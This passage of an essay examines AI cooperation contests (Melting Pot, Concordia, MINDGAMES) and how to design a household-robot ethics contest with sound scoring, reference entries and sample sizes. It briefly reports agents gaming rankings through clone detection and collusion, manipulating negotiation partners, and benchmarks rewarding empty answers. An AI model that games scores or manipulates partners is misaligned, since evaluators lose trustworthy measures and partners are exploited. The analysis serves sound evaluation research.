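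The labels limit this conclusion. A scenario with none of the seven demands may still require a kind of cooperation that the analysis left out, and some demands occur in only a few scenarios. The model also predicted scores poorly for several entries, which Tešić and colleagues left out of their comparison.

More basically, the method infers abilities from the same returns that the contest used for its ranking. The winner's near-perfect ability as a visitor means that its agents earned a lot among strangers. One of the public scenarios was a visit to a population that always cooperates, where a defector would earn the most. The method would count a high return there as skill at visiting, even if the visitor earned it by defecting.

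The study is therefore good evidence that the ranking didn't reflect the abilities the organisers wanted to encourage, but weaker evidence about which agents were cooperative. The background agents' returns and the recorded games in the contest's own report are more direct evidence.

### What Concordia changed

Many of the same organisers ran the Concordia contest a year later. The agents interacted in words, and a language model acted as game master, describing the world and deciding what happened when an agent tried to do something. The five kinds of situation were haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and playing small games on a reality show.

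The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 contest made Melting Pot's winning approach harder to repeat. According to its announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, entrants had to submit a single agent for all the scenarios, so they could not write a separate program for each game. The final scenarios changed the time, place and number of players, and gave the characters life histories that entrants had not seen. The best agents had to play with one another as well as with agents the organisers had written.

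All Concordia entries ran on the same language model, Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, such as the agent's memory, its prompts and the steps it took before acting. This kept richer teams from winning with a better model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports 197 participants, 878 submission attempts and 25 teams in the final evaluation, similar to the 23 teams in the Melting Pot contest's final.

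Concordia kept the resident and visitor tests. In the strike scenario, for example, higher wages would benefit all the workers, but each can earn more today by going to work. In a resident test, most of the workers run the entrant's code, and the test shows whether they keep cooperating even if a few others refuse to strike. In a visitor test, the entrant's agent joins a workforce with established habits and has to work out what they are.

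The organisers also included some background agents that didn't cooperate, to see whether entries could avoid being exploited. Before the contest began, they labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require, so the results could not influence the labels.

### How well the agents did

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest. The scale measures returns, not how often agents cooperated. Scores varied a lot between scenarios, and the average in one was close to 0.9.

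The Cooperative AI Foundation announced that 15 submissions had done better than its best baseline. Smith and colleagues found only five that were clearly better than the baseline they used, a ready-made "rational agent". Both figures can be right, because 15 entries ranked above the rational agent but ten of them led by too little to rule out chance.

Agents did worse in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each label was associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios tested the intended skills. The drops give that reading some support, but these scenarios may also have been harder for other reasons, such as longer conversations or more people to keep track of.

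Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final. Smith and colleagues suspect that teams had tuned their agents to the scenarios they could practise on. The final scenarios may also have been harder, or scores may have dropped because the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, as entrants complained. The size of the drop is unclear because the evidence comes from entrants' own reports.

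Gemma 2 was a small model even by 2024 standards, and it sometimes failed to give a relevant answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would cooperate.

### Did the ranking methods agree?

Smith and colleagues report that the same three agents ranked highest under every ranking method used. Their tables show that this is true of the last round but not of the full field.

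The organisers mainly used Elo ratings and checked them against voting rules that treat each scenario as a voter. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked pairs accepts the clearest head-to-head results first and ignores any later result that would create a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries lets several agents share first place by lottery, removes them, and repeats. A fifth, experimental method applied the lotteries to individual runs without averaging them first.

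| Method | Top three in the full field | Place of the eventual winner |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Megamind, Fluffyagent, Super Agent | 4th |
| Iterative maximal lotteries | Megamind, Super Agent, V2V | 4th |
| Copeland | Megamind, then Cgcal and V2V tied | Tied 2nd |
| Ranked pairs | Super Agent and Megamind tied, then Fluffyagent | 8th |
| Lotteries without averaging | Fluffyagent, then Megamind and Synthetic ToM tied | 13th |

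The eventual winner was Cgcal, by Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University. It ranked from joint second to thirteenth in the full field, depending on the method.

The five agents with the highest Elo ratings then played one another and the rational agent. In this round, Elo and the first three voting rules all ranked Cgcal first, Fluffyagent second and an agent based on loss aversion third, so the choice among these four methods did not affect the prizes.

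The agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold with a different set of agents. Megamind had the highest Elo rating in the full field and, by Copeland's method, beat every other entry. In the last round it had the lowest Elo rating of the six agents, below the ready-made agent. The two Elo rankings put 7 pairs of these six agents in the same order and 8 in the opposite order, a rank correlation of −0.07.

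With only six agents, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that the rankings were unrelated. The finalists' first ratings were also very close, with 26 points between first and fifth, so the stronger agent's expected result was only about 54 per cent. But chance may not be the whole explanation. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, and these may have worked better on the organisers' agents than on other entrants', which would be a real weakness in a contest about cooperating with strangers.

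### Did Concordia's winners cooperate?

All the methods start from the same returns, so they could all produce the same ranking even if it put the best exploiters first. Whether the winners cooperated depends on how they earned their returns, and Smith and colleagues provide less evidence on this than there is for Melting Pot.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Cha designed Cgcal to look for common ground with the other agents while accounting for its own expected profit, which is close to what the organisers meant by cooperation. Smith and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' logs and rate them on ten traits, such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, and these ratings correlated with higher returns. The ratings are a useful second measure, but the logs may show which agents got good deals, so the model may have rated successful agents' traits more favourably.

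Some of Concordia's entrants also tried tricks like the one that won Melting Pot. An agent called Sherlock looked for possible colluders and chose its strategy based on whether it found any. Another, Secret AIgent, tried to detect its own clones and cooperate with them. They came 23rd and 20th respectively out of 26 by Elo rating. It is unclear whether the new design had made the trick less effective or Gemma 2 was bad at carrying it out.

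Agents could also earn a high return in other ways. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational agent, and an agent can use it for mutual benefit or to talk a partner into a bad deal. One entrant described an agent that repeated and altered its opponents' statements to manipulate their reasoning. According to the organisers' report, defecting "typically" reduced an agent's own return, so it may have increased that return in some scenarios.

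It can be hard to tell whether a deal benefits both sides. In one conversation, a character called Maeve is selling bruised apples. She says she paid two coins for each, offers them at one and a half, and then suggests one and a quarter. A language model that summarised the exchange credited her with "cooperative intent". That description would fit a sale that benefits both sides because the apples would otherwise rot, but it would also fit poor negotiating by Maeve if someone else would have paid two coins.

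In a survey of 20 participating teams after the contest, one complaint was that measures such as Elo sometimes didn't match an intuitive idea of cooperation.

### A later contest with a prisoner's dilemma

A 2025 contest outside the Concordia series had similar problems with its rankings. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that 76 teams entered 944 agents in four text games. One was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players exchanged messages before each secret choice. Another was Secret Mafia, in which most players try to find out who is secretly working against the group.

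In Secret Mafia, agents often broke the rules or gave invalid answers. An agent could therefore rise in the ranking through its opponents' errors without being any better at deceiving or detecting anyone. This was far less of a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, whose ranking the organisers consider relatively easy to interpret.

Even so, an agent could climb that ranking without cooperating, because the contest's TrueSkill ratings depend on the order in which players finish. If three agents cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each, they tie, just as they would if they all defected and earned 10 each. If one defects while the others cooperate, and finishes with 40 points to their 15 each, its rating rises even though the group earns 20 points less than if all three had cooperated. The organisers also report the agents' total rewards, which would distinguish the two ties, but a team that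 wants to climb the ranking still has a reason to make sure its partners earn less than it does.

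## How should such a competition be designed, and when should it not be held?

An organiser should first write down the claim that the result is meant to support. A contest can test whether robot A follows the published rule on alcohol more reliably than robot B, but "Robot A is the most ethical" is too broad for any set of test cases. The rule might be, for example, that the robot brings alcohol to any adult who asks and never to anyone under the legal drinking age, whatever the mother says.

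The claim also determines whether the organiser needs a ranking. A family choosing between two robots needs a comparison, but a manufacturer deciding whether a robot is safe enough to sell needs that robot's failure rate, which a comparison with a second robot wouldn't provide. Robohub reports that at the end of the 2021 household-robot contest, one judge said, "There's no right answer, and that's the beauty of it." An organiser who agrees has a good reason to hold a discussion, but not to award a first prize.

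### What should entrants submit?

If the claim is about behaviour, a written proposal isn't enough, although it is much less work than a robot.

One compromise is to ask for written policies and have the same robot, controlled by the same language model, carry out each of them. A team could enter with two pages of instructions and no code, and the organisers would still score what the robot did. The ranking would apply to the policies as that model interprets them. Running the best few policies on a second model would show how much their ranking depends on the choice of model.

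Teams that do write code need a way to check that it will run. *Online Submission and Evaluation System Design for Competition Operations* (Chen, Harabor and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that runs each entry in an isolated container, a packaged software environment, and posts the score. Entrants can use a script to build the same container on their own computers. The system also saves organisers work, and it helped revive a contest on finding routes across maps that had lapsed after 2014 because it was so much work to run. A later contest on coordinating many robots used the same design and drew more than 25 active teams and 825 submissions.

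Expensive hardware can also keep teams out. *Preserving HRI Capabilities* (2023) describes a contest in a mock coffee shop where the organisers provided a TIAGo robot on site and a simulated version of it, so teams didn't need their own.

Starter code can make the ranking harder, though. If five teams each change a few lines of the same program, their robots will behave alike and their scores will be close. SMT-COMP, a yearly contest between programs that work out whether logical formulas can be true, lets a program built on another team's win a division only if it improves on the original's score by at least 10 per cent (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*). The organisers still run such programs and publish their results. A household contest could apply the same rule to robots built on the starter code, although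 the right margin would depend on how precisely the contest can measure performance.

### Which scenarios go into the hidden test?

Organisers can build scenarios by varying the parts of a request. *Challenge Overview* suggests a case in which the boyfriend asks for the mother's drink while a teenager is present, and it places objects at random around the house. Varying four requesters, four recipients, five rooms, three drinks (beer, alcohol-free beer and water) and whether the mother is home gives 480 combinations. Delivering the drink should be the correct response in many of them, because otherwise a robot could score well by refusing every request.

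The organisers also need to know the right answer in each case. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used two criteria that would suit a contest. No reasonable reviewer should dispute the intended answer, and where the answer depends on who is in charge, the scenario should make clear who that is. A respondent to the 2021 poll asked what the robot should do when two parents disagree. Under the alcohol rule the parents' views are irrelevant, so the organisers could use that scenario. For a rule that lets "the parent" decide, they would have to say which parent, or leave the case out.

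The organisers could publish 50 scenarios for practice and keep the rest hidden. They can draw the final set at random after the deadline, so that nobody suspects them of choosing test cases to suit a favourite. SMT-COMP seeds its random draw with numbers that the entrants supply, plus the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index on a later date, so that nobody can predict the draw and anyone can check it afterwards. It also scrambles its problems so that programs can't recognise them by their wording. The organisers could similarly change the names, room layouts and brand of beer in scenarios set in the house.

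A pilot can show which scenarios are worth including. Marot and colleagues compare the best entry's score with a baseline's and with the maximum possible score. The most useful scenarios have a large gap between the baseline and the best entry, and a small gap between the best entry and the maximum. If a simple robot and an excellent one both pass 95 per cent of the beer requests, those requests do little to distinguish them.

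### Who scores the entries, and by what rule?

For the alcohol rule, a program can do most of the scoring, because the simulator records where the beer ended up and how old everyone is. The organisers need human judges only for questions such as whether the robot's explanation was true and polite. In a pilot, two people should score the same sample of runs to show how much of the variation in scores comes from the judges. In Kaplan's tests of language models, most of the noise came from the models, not the AI judge, so extra questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Human judges may vary more than the AI judge did when they score disputed cases.

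The scoring rule has to state how bad each mistake is. SMT-COMP once gave a program 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for "unknown", and took away 4 or 8 points for a wrong answer, depending on its type. A similar scale for the beer could be:

| What the robot does | Points |
|---|---|
| Serves an adult, or refuses a minor | +1 |
| Asks the mother how old the guest is | 0 |
| Refuses an adult | −1 |
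| Serves a minor | −8 |

These scores determine how sure the robot must be before it serves or refuses a guest. If the probability that the guest is an adult is p, serving the beer has an expected score of p − 8(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. Refusing has a positive expected score only if p is below 50 per cent. Asking scores zero, so it is the best choice between those figures, but a robot that asks every time ends up with zero. Parents who think 89 per cent is too low can object to the −8 before the contest.

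The organisers should publish the whole formula before entries arrive, including what happens when a robot crashes, and test it on invented results. Such a test would probably have exposed the scaling mistake in the AssetOpsBench formula. If a language model controls the robots, the rules should also specify its settings, because a robot that won with reasoning on could behave differently if its owner turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but when it reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful.

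### Reference entries

Low turnout makes it harder to tell whether a ranking is valid. With one entry there is nothing to rank. With three similar entries that score 61, 62 and 64 per cent, the organisers can't tell whether the robots are equally good, equally bad, or different in ways the score misses. With hundreds of entries, there will probably be some excellent ones, some terrible ones and a few that exploit the scoring, so the organisers can check whether the score separates them.

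The remedy is for the organisers of a small contest to build such entries themselves:

| Reference entry | Expected result if the scoring works |
|---|---|
| A script that looks up the intended answer | Full marks |
| A careful person steering the robot by remote control | Near the top |
| A good robot altered to ignore age in 10, 20 or 40 per cent of requests | Lower at each step |
| A robot that obeys everyone | Near the bottom |
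| A robot that refuses everything | Near the bottom |
| A robot that serves everyone and explains itself eloquently | Near the bottom |
| One robot entered twice under different names | A tie |

Suppose the organisers simply count passes, and 120 of the 200 scenarios call for a refusal. A robot that refuses everything would score 60 per cent. The three teams scored 61, 62 and 64, so that robot would have finished only four points behind the winner.

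This happened in a benchmark for airline customer-service agents that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Some requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring counted an empty response to them as a success. An agent that returned nothing scored 38 per cent and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The developers could have found the problem in an afternoon by testing an agent that did nothing.

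Zhu and colleagues also recommend a script that solves every task, like the one in the table's first row. If the script can't get full marks, either a scenario is impossible or the scoring is wrong. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in how they judged success.

The altered robots and the duplicate come from Kaplan's method, which borrows from how laboratories check a scale. Two samples of the same model should show no difference, and known amounts of harmful training should produce measurable differences. The method could detect shifts of a few percentage points, but averaging over many kinds of behaviour would have hidden the change, which was concentrated in a few of them. A household contest should therefore check that its overall score falls when a robot gets worse only at handling alcohol, or publish a separate alcohol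 score.

Reference entries can include only the bad robots that the organisers think of, so an entrant may find a trick they missed. The good robot also reflects the organisers' idea of good behaviour, so its high score can't persuade someone who rejects the alcohol rule. If only one team enters, reference entries don't make its robot the winner of a contest, but they do let the organisers report, for example, that it did much better than blind obedience and worse than a careful person. SMT-COMP's organisers may add programs for comparison, but those programs can't win and don't count towards the minimum of two teams.

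### How many scenarios does a ranking need?

Suppose robot A would pass 70 per cent of all the requests the contest is meant to cover, and robot B would pass 65 per cent. The organisers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference between robots that are really equal. If each robot faces its own set of scenarios, the usual formula gives the number per robot:

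n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. The second bracket measures how much pass-or-fail results vary, and 0.05 is the gap between the robots. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small differences take many scenarios to detect. Separating 70 per cent from 60 would take only about 350 scenarios, and separating 70 from 50 about 90.

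Testing both robots on the same scenarios can lower the number considerably. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that the gain depends on whether the systems find the same questions hard. If a dark kitchen makes both robots fail, that scenario lowers both scores without affecting the gap. Only scenarios that one robot passes and the other fails help to separate them:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Same result for both | Scenarios needed |
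|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | 19.5% | 56% | About 1,370 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 78% | About 680 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% | About 310 |

A leads by five points in every row. The first row shows the case where the robots' results are unrelated, and the second corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

Robots built from the same starter code will often get the same results, and the gap between their scores will probably be small. If two robots' results differ on 10 per cent of scenarios and one leads by only one percentage point, the contest needs about 7,800 scenarios to rank them. Starter code can therefore bring in more entries but make ranking them impractical.

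The scenarios must also be independent. The 480 combinations of requester, room and drink are not, because a robot that mistakes alcohol-free beer for beer will fail a whole group of them for that one reason. Kaplan asked each of 30 questions in six wordings and treated the question as the unit, so the 180 prompts counted as 30. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was about three times as large after allowing for the grouping of questions by passage. Bringing it back down to its original size would take about nine times as many passages.

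Repeating each scenario helps if the robot's behaviour varies from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repeats can't make up for a narrow choice of scenarios.

If people had to judge 1,370 runs at five minutes each, judging each entry would take about 114 hours. Even contests with automatic scoring run into limits on computing time. *The 2014 SMT Competition* reports that different samples of problems had often produced different rankings, so the organisers used every eligible problem that year. By 2025 the contest took almost ten years of processor time, and the organisers reduced the number of problems for 2026.

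### When should entries share a place?

Organisers who can't run enough scenarios to separate close entries should declare them tied. Suppose entries A and B face the same 200 scenarios, and A passes 140 while B passes 130. Their results differ on 44 scenarios, of which A passes 27 and B passes 17. Two equally good entries would split 44 such scenarios at least this unevenly about 17 per cent of the time, so the organisers shouldn't call A the winner.

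Robots that tie may not be equally good. In this example, the data are compatible with anything from A being about 11 points better to B being one or two points better. The organisers should publish that range, as Kaplan does when a test finds no change.

The significance test also has to be stricter when there are more entries. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to rule out chance. Each of the three would have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold if it had been the only comparison. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and comparing the models question by question might have separated some of these pairs.

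The rules should state in advance how entries share prizes. For example, every robot that the test can't separate from the top scorer could get an equal share. SMT-COMP once broke ties by computing time, which makes sense for programs meant to be fast, but not for robots judged on how well they follow a rule.

### Rehearsing the contest

Organisers rarely find every fault by reading their own rules, so a rehearsal is valuable. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that find and repair software security flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the semifinal, which cut the field from 42 teams to 7, also exposed two flaws in the competition's design.

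In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a repair only if it had first proved that the flaw existed, for example with an input that crashed the software. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the proofs from all the teams. The semifinal's other problem was that teams had to do a lot of engineering to adapt their systems to each software project, so the final used a common testing framework.

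The household contest could easily have a flaw like the first. Suppose a robot gets points for refusing the daughter only if it has correctly estimated her age from its camera. A team with excellent rules but poor image recognition would then score badly in a contest meant to test norms. To prevent this, the organisers could tell every robot each person's age, or score recognition separately.

The semifinal served as a rehearsal, but it eliminated teams, some of which may have been good at repairs. Before the final, the organisers also ran three unscored rounds on separate problems that resembled the real ones. A small contest could run similar rounds with two or three volunteer teams and the reference entries. People should also watch some of the runs that the program marks as passes. When Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, they found that 38 to 46 per cent of the repairs from two standard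 AI tools were wrong, although they had passed every automatic check.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a similar example from outside competitions, tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific methods. A pilot exposed shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. In the final version, the agents couldn't reach the hidden test data, and a separate agent calculated the scores.

Rehearsals don't catch every fault. One project in the cyber challenge's final needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems that finished second and third. A low score could therefore reflect an outage instead of a lack of ability, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell which. They recommend that organisers enter their own baseline systems, because their later laboratory tests showed that a system that had reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the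 top three.

### What should the organisers publish?

The most useful record to publish is the result of every entry, including the reference entries, on every scenario. Anyone can then resample the scenarios, try other weights or check the ties. The organisers should also publish each judge's scores and the number of teams that registered, submitted and were ranked.

Organisers need to plan some of the post-contest work before the contest starts. In the cyber challenge, teams chose which logs to upload, and the records were designed for live monitoring, so nobody could fully reconstruct why systems had failed. Marot and colleagues recommend sending all participants, including those who did badly, a questionnaire about their background, methods and time spent. They advise announcing it in the last few days of the contest, before people move on. Organisers of a household contest should also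 send it to teams that registered but never submitted, since those teams know most about why people drop out. Marot and colleagues suggest setting aside at least a year for the work after a contest.

Publishing the hidden scenarios lets outsiders look for mistakes, but the organisers then can't reuse them as a hidden test. They could release half and keep the other half for the next round, which would also let them compare results between years.

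### Alternatives to a ranked contest

An organiser may be able to get what they need without ranking anyone:

| Option | What the organiser gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for test cases | Many ways in which robots go wrong | Any evidence of which robot is best |
| A shared benchmark suite | Results that researchers can compare over years | A common deadline and, over time, unfamiliar test cases |
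| Commissioned entries | A known number of finished, varied robots | Ideas from people the organiser didn't think to ask |
| A pass mark | A decision on each robot, even if only one enters | Differences between robots that pass |
| Unranked awards | Recognition for several kinds of good work | A comparison that a buyer could use |

Paying for test cases suits the beer problem because people find awkward cases quickly. The judges in 2021 came up with the drunk mother and the armed thief in a single session. The Global AI Value Challenge pays for dilemmas, and an organiser could pay for any request that makes an existing robot break the published rule. But cases chosen because robots fail them can't show how often a robot would fail in an ordinary house.

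A shared benchmark suite stays open, so a team can take eight months if it needs to. Marot and colleagues note that benchmarks also encourage people to share code and can sort results by several scores, whereas a competition usually has one ranking. However, developers can tune their systems to the cases for years, and somebody has to maintain the suite and add new cases.

Commissioning entries is the most direct way to address low turnout. An organiser could pay four teams to build a rule-based robot, one that learns from examples, one controlled by a language model and one that combines these methods. At 80 hours per team and $50 an hour, this would cost $16,000, far more than the 2021 prize, but the organiser could expect four entries. The teams would have less reason to hide their methods from one another, but they might also have less reason to do more than the contract requires.

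Checking whether entries meet a pass mark often takes fewer scenarios than ranking entries that perform similarly. If a robot makes no mistakes in 300 independent scenarios that represent the requests it will face, the organisers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. They still have to justify the 1 per cent limit, which may be reasonable for refusing an adult a beer but far too high for giving bleach to a baby.

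Unranked awards suit work that judges can recognise as good but can't rank. SMT-COMP (2023) had an exhibition track in which teams showed programs that produced checkable proofs. The track had no set format or ranking, and the organisers planned to assess entries qualitatively. A household contest could give awards for the clearest explanation to a teenager or the most instructive failure. Such awards may attract fewer teams if entrants mainly want to show that they beat someone.

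A ranked contest is a poor choice if the organisers can't agree on a rule to score against, if their scoring can't distinguish the good reference robots from the bad ones, or if the differences they expect between entries are too small to detect with the number of scenarios they can run. They can test for the first two problems before inviting anyone to enter.

Turnout is harder to predict, so the rules should cover what happens if few teams submit. In its early years, SMT-COMP reported results for divisions with fewer than three entrants but declared no winner. A household robot contest could do the same and split the prize money equally among the robots that reach the pass mark. Teams would then know from the start that they could win money even if no other team finished a robot.
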